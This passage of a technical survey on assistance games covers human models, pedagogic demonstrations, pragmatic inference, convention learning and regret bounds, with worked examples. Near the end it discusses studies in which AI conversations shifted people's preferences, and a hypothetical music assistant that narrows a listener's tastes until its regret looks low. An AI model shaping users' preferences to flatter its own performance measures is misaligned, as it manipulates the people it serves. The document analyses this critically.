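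Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant for each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. Assistants trained with the near-optimal models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. They tried one of the assistants trained with a combined model with 16 people, who needed significantly fewer building actions than when working alone. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They could see a blueprint of the house, so none of them was still learning what to build. The study also didn't test the assistants trained with the other human models on people, so we don't know whether the simulated ranking holds for them.

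### A procedure for designers

The simulated humans should differ in ways that could change the assistant's decisions. A reasonable minimum is a learner who explores too little, one who reacts only to the last outcome, one who keeps exploring, one who already learns very well, and someone who knows her preferences from the start. Each type should also have a version whose tastes drift, one who doesn't know about some of the options, and one who gradually adopts the assistant's advice. If records of real users exist, at least one model should be based on them and match both their individual choices and how well they do without the assistant.

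The main measure is the change in reward compared with the same human playing alone on the same problems. Accurate inference is not enough, since an assistant can learn a lot about someone and still act too late to help. The designer should look at each assistant's worst result as well as its average, and include problems where the human's habits are an advantage. Pairing each assistant with the human it was built for also tests the training. If the assistant hurts that human, or another assistant helps her clearly more, the training has failed and the assistant's other results are unreliable.

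Whether to assist at all depends on who the users are. In Chan and colleagues' table, the ε-greedy assistant gains an average of 1.29 with the four weaker learners and loses 1.09 with the Gittins learner. If the weaker four are equally common, assistance helps on average as long as fewer than about 54% of users learn as well as the Gittins strategy, though those users would still do worse with it. An assistant that can recognise such users should copy their suggestions. It should do the same for anyone whose choices are very improbable under all of its models, or when the plausible models disagree about whether stepping in would help.

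A trial with people then needs a group that gets no help. In the comics study, 74 participants chose every series themselves, and their ratings totaled 319 on average. With the four bandit algorithms, the average total ranged from 308 to 324, so the best one added only about 0.1 points per comic.

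## Reading demonstrations given in order to teach

A human who knows what she wants and is teaching it to an assistant may accept a slightly worse result now, because an assistant that understands her will get better results for both of them later.

### When acting well alone is a mistake

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game in which a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paper clip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

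Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to act as if she were alone infers from the two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her, so the pair earns 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5, since only an indifferent person working alone would do that. It then makes 50 of each, and the pair earns 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own work to gain 4.1 from the robot's.

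One of each is her better choice whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that knows she does this should still respond to one of each by making 50 of each, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that when a robot assumes the human acts like an expert who ignores it, the human's best response can be to act differently.

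The proof shows that teaching can help, but in this game it helps little on average. The signal matters for only 11% of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all values, the pair earns 69 without the signal and about 69.3 with it.

Teaching helped more consistently in a simulated navigation task from the same paper. The human steered a robot around a grid for half the time, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting square. An expert steered straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher chose a path that balanced reward against how well the path matched the features a robot would expect to see under the true θ. In the paper's example, this path visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost significantly less reward after the teacher's demonstrations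 than after the expert's.

The teacher did best with a robot that expected her to be fairly good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path. If the robot expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same path, so she cannot show the robot which one is right.

### Four roles and the recursion between them

Milli and Dragan define the literal and pedagogic roles recursively, each in terms of the one before. Let d be a demonstration, H_k(d | θ) the probability that a human at round k gives it, and R_k(θ | d) the assistant's belief after seeing it.

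The literal human, H₀, favours demonstrations that earn more reward, with H₀(d | θ) ∝ exp(r(d; θ)). The literal assistant, R₀, assumes the human is H₀. The pedagogic human, H₁, favours demonstrations that lead R₀ to believe the true θ, and the pragmatic assistant, R₁, assumes the human is H₁.

If all rewards and all demonstrations are equally likely beforehand, two equations cover every round:

R_k(θ | d) ∝ H_k(d | θ)

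H_{k+1}(d | θ) ∝ R_k(θ | d).

In Milli and Dragan's example, a person can walk to her goal over grass or along a pavement. The pavement is always allowed, and the assistant must find out whether the grass is. If the grass is allowed, the literal human takes either route with probability 1/2. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. A literal assistant that sees her on the grass therefore concludes that the grass is allowed. If it sees her on the pavement, it assigns "not allowed" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

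A teacher who wants to show that the grass is allowed anticipates this. The literal assistant will give the truth a probability of 1 if she takes the grass and 1/3 if she takes the pavement. She chooses in proportion to these numbers, so she takes the grass 75% of the time. A pragmatic assistant expects that, and when it sees her on the pavement it gives "not allowed" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Further rounds continue the pattern:

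| Round | Human takes the grass when it is allowed | Assistant's belief in "not allowed" after seeing the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (literal) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 (pedagogic, pragmatic) | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 8/9 |

Both columns approach 1 slowly, and the assistant's belief first passes 99% in round 49. In the limit the two players share a perfect code, in which grass means "allowed" and pavement means "not allowed". A teacher who always picked the most informative route would create this code in a single round, as the illustration in Milli and Dragan's paper shows. Milli and Dragan use the gentler rule in their equations because they consider it unrealistic for a person to find the most informative demonstration every time.

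*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) describes the recursion as repeated rescaling of a table. The table starts with the initial probabilities, with a row for each demonstration and a column for each possible reward. The assistant's step rescales each row to sum to 1, and the human's step rescales each column to sum to 1. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that this process always converges when the possibilities are discrete.

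The players' reasoning need not lead to certainty. The perfect code in the grass example depends on the assumption that a literal human never walks on forbidden grass. Suppose she does so by mistake 5% of the time. Rescaling rows and columns doesn't change the ratio between the products of the table's two diagonals, which is (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 × 0.05) = 19. In the final table, where every row and column sums to 1, the larger entries must therefore be √19/(1 + √19), or about 0.81. After seeing the human take the pavement, the assistant's belief in "not allowed" levels off at this value, however many rounds the players imagine.

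In that final table the teacher also walks on forbidden grass 19% of the time, almost four times as often as the careless literal human. Reward enters the recursion only in round 0, so after that she chooses walks for what they convey, regardless of the damage to the lawn. She takes the misleading route fairly often because she chooses in proportion to the assistant's belief. A model of someone who teaches while getting something done has to include the reward in every round.

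### Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gave assistance games such a model. Its human tries to maximise the pair's total reward, and she teaches only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will increase that reward.

Let b be the assistant's belief about θ, and let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect after actions a_H and a_R. The human sees what the assistant is about to do and follows the softmax rule:

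π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

The assistant updates its belief with the same probabilities:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ).

The two equations depend on each other, because an action's value to the human depends on what the assistant will believe afterwards, and that belief depends on which actions the human finds valuable. A pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium solves both equations at once, with the assistant also choosing the action with the highest expected Q. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step of the task, where no later belief matters.

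They tested it in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread, so the human needs its help, but she can't tell it the recipe. In one scenario, she wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. When she waits instead of acting, a literal robot still believes she wants salad, while the pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and switches to soup.

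With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

| Human | Literal pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither pair does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. The advantage at higher β is large, but it can't be attributed to either player alone because both differ between the columns. The assistant also always has an exact model of its partner.

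### A cheaper Bellman update

Solving the game took a lot of computation, even for a kitchen with a few recipes. In the 2016 reduction of the game to a POMDP, a hypothetical coordinator picks an action for the assistant and a decision rule for the human at each step. A decision rule assigns a human action to every possible θ, so the coordinator chooses among |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| combinations. With three actions for each player and six recipes, there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 combinations at every step.

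*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the decision rules from this list. A Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the values one step later. The paper's version uses the human's knowledge of θ, which lets her work out the value of each of her actions once the assistant's plan is fixed.

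A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action a_R now and a further plan v(a_H) for each action the human might take in reply. Let α_σ(s) be the expected reward from following σ in state s, where s now includes θ. The value of a human action is then

Q_H(s, a_H; σ) = Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · α_{v(a_H)}(s′),

and the value of the plan is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a_H; σ).

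R(s) is the immediate reward. For a perfectly rational human, the sum over a_H reduces to the Q-value of her best action. The algorithm can work out her choice from the plan, so it searches over only the assistant's three actions instead of 2,187 combinations. Malik and colleagues prove that the algorithm still finds the optimal policy. The update also works for an imperfect human if her choice probabilities depend only on her Q-values, as they do under the softmax rule.

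They compared the two updates on cooking tasks with two ingredients. With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times faster, taking 0.11 seconds instead of 395. With four or more, the old update ran out of memory, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds. When they added a third ingredient, the new update took five seconds, and the old one hadn't finished after two hours. Combined with an approximate search method, the new update also handled a task with about 10¹⁰ states.

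Because Malik and colleagues could solve larger games, they could study how the players behaved in them. In one game the human wants either a sandwich (meat and two slices of bread) or soup (meat, one slice of bread and two portions of tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. A literal human begins with any ingredient her recipe needs, which often leaves the robot unsure which dish she wants. The pedagogic human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but here the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because it knows she would have started on the tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

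Pragmatic-pedagogic pairs cooked the right recipe every time in these tests, whereas literal pairs failed up to half the time. Pairs still succeeded in over 90% of games when the simulated human was only noisily rational, but success fell to about 70% or less when she didn't teach at all. Malik and colleagues had only a very preliminary pilot study to suggest that real people would teach.

### Newer methods that avoid solving the whole game

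Games of this period had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues could handle far more in Minecraft because they did not solve for a joint equilibrium. They fixed the human model, which left the assistant with an ordinary POMDP. They trained a network to predict the hidden house and the human's next action, and the assistant used these predictions to search ahead. In simulation, it built 27% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

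The assistant still learned from informative actions. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. But a correction like that makes sense without any agreement between the players. With a fixed human model, the two can't develop a new signal together, as the sandwich-maker and her robot did.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the teaching but limit it to one round of reasoning beyond the literal players. Their starting point is that the literal assistant's 2/3 in the grass example is a ceiling. If the assistant's prior probability for "not allowed" is b, seeing the pavement can raise it to at most

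2b/(1 + b).

The human can't raise this limit by acting more carefully, because the formula already assumes that she makes no mistakes. With b = 0.2 the probability is 1/3, so the assistant still guesses that the grass is allowed. She could repeat the walk. Each walk doubles the odds, so three walks in total would bring the probability to 2/3.

In some tasks, the human cannot repeat a demonstration. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a human and a robot each place one of the last two blocks of a structure. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A human who wants the first shape has to place her block at the side, which also fits the second shape. If the robot initially gave the second shape a probability above 2/3, it will build that shape whatever she does.

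A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the second shape to begin with the top block, so it takes a side block as a request for the first. Neither signal reduces the reward, because the second shape needs both blocks and the order doesn't matter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of reasoning is enough for optimal play whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. Checking this condition takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player. If one action is the best signal for two goals, their method doesn't apply.

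The result also requires the imagined literal robot to make mistakes. Suppose its probability for the first shape starts at 0.2. If it always took its best action, it would build the second shape after either signal, and the human would have no reason to prefer one signal to the other. Now suppose it follows the softmax rule and each correct block is worth 1. If the robot's β is 1, a human who wants the second shape gains 0.44 by starting with the top block. If it is 10, she gains only 0.0025. To choose the right signal 99% of the time, she would need a β of her own of about 10 when the robot's is 1, and about 1,800 when the robot's is 10. The proof handles this by letting her become perfectly rational, so that she acts on any difference, however small.

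### Several conventions can be equally stable

Waiting signals that the human wants soup in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, but a sandwich in Malik and colleagues' example. Each human-robot pair understands its own signal because the two players worked out their policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They leave explaining how two independent players would arrive at the same pair of policies to later work.

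Fisac and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is that each button requests the object of the same color. But if she thinks the robot takes blue to mean red, she will press blue when she wants the red object, and the robot will be right to fetch the red one. Both conventions are equilibria, because neither the human nor the robot can gain by switching alone. In a third equilibrium, she presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons.

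Players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium even when they share a reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that the loss can be arbitrarily large, and explains that the players stay there because it is risky for one of them to abandon a convention when the other does not. For example, if fetching the right object is worth 1, fetching the wrong one is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0, a robot that currently ignores the buttons should start obeying them only if it is more than 99% sure that the human means blue by the blue button. The paper also notes that, under a wide range of conditions, players who learn independently with some exploration tend to end up in the less risky equilibrium.

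People often settle on whichever convention seems most natural, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will have to account for this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the literal human as the natural starting point. This works for the lawn and the blocks, where the actions already have different effects. It doesn't work for the buttons, because someone acting without regard to the robot has no reason to press one rather than the other. All four entries of the starting table are then 1/2, and rescaling doesn't change them. The players need an outside association, such as colour, or enough rounds together to learn a code.

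### What both players have to share

A convention also works only if both players calculate it from the same starting point. In Fisac and colleagues' equilibrium, the human must know the assistant's current belief or infer it from the assistant's actions. The model treats her errors about that belief as part of the noise in her choices.

Small disagreements do little harm if the teaching is gentle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, prove that two players who start the recursion from slightly different priors or tables arrive at slightly different policies. In their simulations, players who completed the recursion were less affected by such differences than players who stopped after one round.

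Wang and colleagues also model greedier players, who concentrate on the most informative choices. They raise each entry of the starting table to the power λ before the rescaling begins. At λ = 1 the players follow the ordinary recursion, and as λ grows, each policy approaches a fixed code. A larger λ makes communication more precise when the players agree but magnifies any disagreement.

In the button example, suppose the human leans towards "blue means blue" by 55 to 45, and the robot leans the other way by the same amount. At λ = 1, the robot identifies the right object 49.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% if both leaned the same way, so the disagreement hardly matters. At λ = 10, the figures are 21% and 79%. As λ grows without limit, they approach 0% and 100%.

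The players also have to agree on how many rounds of reasoning to carry out. In the grass example, a wrong guess about this number changes only the strength of the assistant's belief, such as 0.8 instead of 2/3. In other games, one round too many reverses the player's action. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose between two options for 15 rounds and gave them 5 points whenever their choices differed. All pairs started with matching choices. An agent that reacted only to its partner's last choice would switch, while an agent that reasoned one level deeper expected its partner to switch and so stayed put. A pair with one agent of each kind scored the full 75 points. When both agents reasoned at the same one of these two levels, they both switched or both stayed, and scored 0.

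The mismatch mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents more random, because more pairs of choices worked. An agent that tracked which level best predicted its partner's past choices scored at least 70 points with every partner whose level was fixed. But two adaptive agents that each relied on the level that had predicted best so far scored 0 with each other, because both kept adjusting at the same time. They averaged 68 when they instead chose among the levels at random, favouring the more accurate ones. These were pairs of AI agents with no hidden goal to teach, so the scores don't carry over directly to people. Still, an assistant that adapts to its teacher could have the same problem with a person who is still working out how it interprets her.

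## Learning a shared signalling code over repeated rounds

If the human with the blue and red buttons and her robot start with opposite codes and both switch after every failure, they never agree, but if the robot switches while the human keeps her code, they agree after the first failure. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this approach in learning algorithms for assistance games with many rounds and no agreed signals. Neither player has to do the pedagogic reasoning that lets a pair agree on a signal in a single round.

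### The repeated game

Before play begins, nature (the usual name for whatever determines the preferences) fixes a sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The human sees the current preference θ_t and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not θ_t, and responds.
3. Both see the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on θ_t and the two actions.

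In this setting, the assistant can try a response and find out how well it worked, unlike in the assistive bandit, where it never sees a reward. It therefore doesn't need a model of the human, but in most real tasks someone has to give it a score after every round.

The human learns more than the assistant from each round. She knows θ_t and the reward function, so she can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant learns only what its own response earned.

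A policy for the human assigns an action π_H(θ) to every preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to every human action. Assistance regret compares the reward the players earned with a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same preferences:

R_α = α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r_t.

Here r_t is the reward the players received in round t. If the best fixed pair would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds and the players earned 4,500, their regret is 3,500 for α = 1 and about 557 for α = 0.632.

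### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

With N preferences, M_H human actions and M_A responses, there are M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of policies. Ten preferences, five human actions and ten responses give almost 10¹² pairs.

Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the human's best policy is easy to find, because for each preference she picks the action that leads to the highest reward. The search then only has to choose the assistant's response to each of her actions. These choices have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, because a new response adds less when existing ones already serve most of her preferences.

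Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a known method for such problems. It finds a fractional plan, which might split a button equally between tea and coffee, and then draws a definite plan at random. The draw leaves some wants unmet. Suppose each of k signals independently has a 1/k chance of getting the response that satisfies a particular want. These chances add up to 1, but the probability that at least one signal gets that response is only 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k. This is 75% for two signals and 70% for three, and it falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

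No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every game, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. The problem is hard because different responses can satisfy some of the same wants. Suppose a cook can make stew, curry or salad for someone who has six equally common cravings but only two signals, so the cook can use at most two dishes. Stew satisfies cravings 1 to 4, curry satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and salad satisfies 3, 4 and 6. Stew is the best single dish, but the best pair is curry and salad, which together satisfy all six cravings. With 50 dishes and ten signals, there are about ten billion menus of ten dishes to compare.

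This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some menu satisfies every craving from cases where no menu satisfies noticeably more than 63%. A fast learning algorithm that guaranteed 70% in the long run could distinguish them, because we could run it on randomly drawn cravings and check whether any of its policies scores well above 63%. Every problem whose solutions are easy to check would then have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe.

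The limit concerns the worst case in large games, and a computer can search a small game completely. The limit also disappears when each response satisfies exactly one want, as in the pure signalling game that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues studied in *Communication Games*, an earlier version of this work. The players then only have to find the most frequent wants and give each one a signal. Where the limit does apply, a 63% guarantee can be weak. If two objects are equally popular, a robot that ignores the buttons already fetches the right one half the time.

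### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

The players also have to reach matching policies without a common controller. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm, the human runs a planner that chooses policies for both players from the record of past preferences. She follows her policy, and the assistant, which can't see the plan, has to learn its own from rewards.

Whenever she changes her policy, the assistant's old responses may become wrong. An assistant that judged each response by its total record would adapt slowly, since 1,000 rounds under an old code could take about as many rounds to outweigh. It therefore needs low tracking regret, which compares it with a sequence of policies that changes a limited number of times. The paper's central lemma bounds the loss:

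assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + assistant's tracking regret + δT.

The last term covers the small probability δ that the planner changes its policies more often than expected.

To keep changes rare, the planner tends to stay with its current fractional plan. It also reuses the same random draw to turn each fractional plan into a definite one, so the code changes only when the fractional plan does. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner can switch quickly when a different response starts to work better.

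If we ignore constants and logarithms, the planner changes its policies about √T times over T rounds, and an assistant that tracks p changes loses about √(T · p) in reward. Setting p = √T gives a loss of about T^(3/4). For example, 10,000 rounds give about 100 changes and a loss of about 1,000. The players thus earn about 63% of the best joint reward, minus a shortfall of order T^(3/4). The shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows.

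If the human and the assistant share a code-book from the start, they can reduce the shortfall over T rounds to order √T (√T is 100 when T = 10,000). When the plan changes, the human plays a secret random sequence of actions as an alarm, then spells out the assistant's new policy in code. The alarm has to be long enough that she is unlikely to play it by accident. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 27 rounds, and spelling out a policy with two possible responses takes two more. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Whether players can reach this rate without a code-book is an open question for assistance games in general, although *Communication Games* gives a method for pure signalling.

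The figures of 1,000 and 100 leave out constants, logarithms and factors for the number of actions. Even with two actions for each player, the logarithms and action factors raise the bounds at T = 10,000 to about 40,000 without a code-book and 37,000 with one, more than anyone could earn in 10,000 rounds. If the remaining constants are 1, the guarantees become informative after about 260 million rounds without a code-book and two million with one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, and actual losses could be far smaller. For example, if the human never changes her code for two buttons, the robot needs at most one mistake per button to learn it.

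### When earlier rounds change what the human wants

All these guarantees require the preferences to be chosen before play begins. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee low assistance regret when each preference can be chosen in response to both players' earlier behavior.

The proof uses a game in which the assistant has to name the human's preference, but she has one fewer signal than there are possible preferences. With three preferences, A, B and C, she has two signals. If one signal leads the assistant to name A with probability above 1/2, and a signal does the same for B, they must be different signals, so neither can lead to C with probability above 1/2. At least one preference therefore always has a success rate of 1/2 or less, and nature picks that preference each round. Over the whole game, however, one of the three preferences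 came up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The players therefore do worse than that fixed code by at least 1/6 per round on average, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds.

With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the shortfall is at least (N − 2)/(2N) per round, which approaches 1/2 as N grows. The proof rules out matching 63% of the best fixed pair when there are five or more preferences, but it does not rule this out for three or four. With three, for example, players would need only 0.42, which is 63% of 2/3.

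This result depends on there being fewer signals than preferences. If every preference had its own signal, the human could keep one code forever and the assistant could eliminate wrong answers one by one, making at most N(N − 1) mistakes whatever nature did. The result also depends on the players randomising separately. If they shared a random draw that nature couldn't see, they could keep varying which preference had no signal and succeed two thirds of the time with three preferences.

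The benchmark also becomes hard to interpret when preferences react to play. A fixed code for A and B would have done well on the preferences that actually came up, but if the players had used it, nature could have chosen C every time and they would have earned no reward.

*Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018) contains a similar case, resembling a person who gets bored. A player chooses between two options and loses 1 whenever they repeat their last choice. If they may switch at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds, they lose at least 9,899. With the recorded losses held fixed, the better option would have lost at most 5,000, so regret is about 4,900 or more. But a player who had stuck to one option would have lost 9,999, because every choice after the first would have been a repeat.

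*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a different measure for such cases, policy regret. It compares a player's result with what another sequence of actions would have earned if the environment had reacted to that sequence instead. The difference matters when an assistant can shape tastes. Suppose a music assistant plays only pop until its listener wants nothing else. Judged by her final preferences, the assistant has almost no assistance regret, even if playing jazz as well would have given her tastes that brought her more pleasure.

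Evidence suggests that a short interaction can change what people choose next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a person. In a 28-day study with 981 participants, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

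This could be learning rather than a change in taste, since participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected. Preferences can also move the other way with experience. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people at first found AI that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than AI that avoided one, but the appeal of the relationship-seeking AI declined over the month-long study.

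Neither pattern looks like an opponent who always picks the worst possible preference, so the impossibility result doesn't show that assistants must fail such people. But designers can't rely on guarantees that assume preferences are independent of what the assistant does. Arora and colleagues prove that low policy regret is impossible in general for a single player, but possible if the environment reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. The player repeats each choice for a batch of rounds, so that most of the batch shows the environment's settled reaction. This keeps policy regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3) for an ordinary bandit. Batching helps less if an early conversation changes someone's tastes for years, and extending it to two players who must also learn a code would take further work.

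### What the human would have to do

The assistant's part is fairly easy to implement because it needs only its list of responses and a reward after each round. The human's part is unrealistic if taken literally. She has to know the reward for every combination of actions and preferences, including ones she has never tried, and run an optimisation algorithm in her head. Her plan depends only on her past preferences, so she must follow it even while the assistant keeps misunderstanding her. The code-book version also requires her to memorise a random alarm and a code for policies. Software could do all this for her, but it would need to see her preference to encode it, and it could then send that preference directly to the assistant.

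The general advice to keep signals stable is much closer to how people behave. In *Role Asymmetry and Code Transmission in Signaling Games*, Moreno and Baggio (2015) found that when one person always sent signals and the other always interpreted them, senders tended to keep their initial code while receivers adjusted. When the players swapped roles every round, they shared the work of adjusting.

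People can also learn simple codes far faster than the bounds require. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had groups of six senders and six receivers play 60 rounds with changing partners and symbols with no obvious meaning. With two equally common states, most players followed a shared code by round 30. With three states, only three of ten groups reached a clear code, though all ten were more successful at the end than at the start. When one of two states came up 90% of the time, four of eight groups failed to establish a code, often because receivers mostly guessed the common state. An assistant could similarly keep guessing what a person usually wants and neglect their rarer wants.

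Continuous controls may be easier, because similar commands can have similar effects. *First Contact* (2022) describes an interface that learned to interpret a user's commands without rewards or knowledge of the task. It adjusted so that different commands had reliably different effects, while the user adapted to it. In tests, 12 people moved a cursor with a distorted mouse, and one expert played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The method produced a working interface in less than 30 minutes of training.

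But people don't always keep one meaning for each signal. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) had senders place tokens on boxes to help a partner find bananas and avoid scorpions. With two bananas, one scorpion and two tokens, senders marked both bananas 98% of the time. With only one token, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time, and most receivers understood to open the other boxes. This reversal was the most common response the first time it was useful, so the players hadn't learned it by trial and error. The reversal also depended on knowledge the players shared. When a wall hid the number of bananas from the receiver, senders marked the scorpion only 48% of the time.

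An assistant that learned one fixed meaning for each action would open the box with the scorpion. It could learn a separate code for every situation, but that would take many more rounds and still fail the first time a new situation arose. To understand these senders, it would have to work out, as their human partners did, which message made sense given what both players could see.

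## Choosing between a literal and a pedagogic reading

A person who keeps to the pavement beside a lawn may be teaching her assistant that the grass is forbidden, or she may just be walking. An assistant that doesn't know which may mistake ordinary behaviour for a message if it is pragmatic, or miss a real message if it is literal. Milli and Dragan proved in 2019 that, whatever the task, the human and assistant do at least as well when the assistant misses a real message as when it mistakes ordinary behaviour for one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in July 2026 that a literal assistant can leave the human with no way to get what she wants.

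### The ranking and its three-line proof

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human with policy H and an assistant with policy R can expect together. H₀ is the literal human and R₀ the literal assistant, H₁ is the pedagogic human and R₁ the pragmatic assistant. The theorem ranks the four pairings:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with her.
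- H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by assumption.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

The assistant must respond optimally to the kind of human it expects. The human only has to do as well as a literal human would with a literal assistant, so she can be a clumsy teacher. The payoff can be either the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the assistant's inference.

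In the original grass example, both assistants guess "not allowed" when they see the human on the pavement, so the choice of reading makes no difference. It matters when the best action depends on how sure the assistant is. Suppose a right guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores 0, and asking the human first scores 0.8, because the human always answers correctly but finds the question a nuisance. Suppose also that the grass is allowed half the time and that a teacher always walks on it when it is allowed.

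A literal assistant that sees her on the pavement assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. Guessing would yield 0.67 on average, so it asks. A pragmatic assistant assigns probability 1, so it guesses without asking. In each calculation below, the first product is for walks on the grass and the second is for walks on the pavement.

| Human | Assistant | Calculation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
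| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Literal | Literal | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 | 0.75 |

The proportional rule in Milli and Dragan's own equations can violate the seemingly mild assumption about the human. Suppose a person wants either a red or a blue object and has a button for each, plus a blank one. If she ignores how the robot will interpret her, she presses the matching button 90% of the time and the blank one 10%. A literal robot has to guess when she presses the blank button, so it fetches the right object 95% of the time. A teacher who follows the proportional rule weights each button by the probability the robot would assign to the right object after she presses it, which is 1 for the matching button and 1/2 for the blank one. She therefore presses the blank button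 a third of the time, and the success rate falls to 83%. A pragmatic robot would act just like the literal one here, so it would succeed 95% of the time with the literal human. That is better than the literal robot does with the teacher, which reverses the order of the two mismatches.

The assumption about the assistant can fail too. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) simulated all four pairings of teacher and learner, using robot arms that move blocks towards one of 35 goals. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner inferred an ordinary teacher's goal 61% of the time, while a literal learner inferred a pedagogic teacher's goal 50% of the time. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the figures were 76% and 80%, the order the theorem predicts.

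The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call pragmatic has no model of its teacher. In training, it earns extra reward when it can infer its own goal from its own movements, which makes it better at inferring anyone's goal. With 100 demonstrations, it also beat the literal learner by 61% to 31% when the teacher was ordinary. The literal learner was therefore not a best response to that teacher, so the theorem does not apply to these robots.

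### How likely the human is to teach

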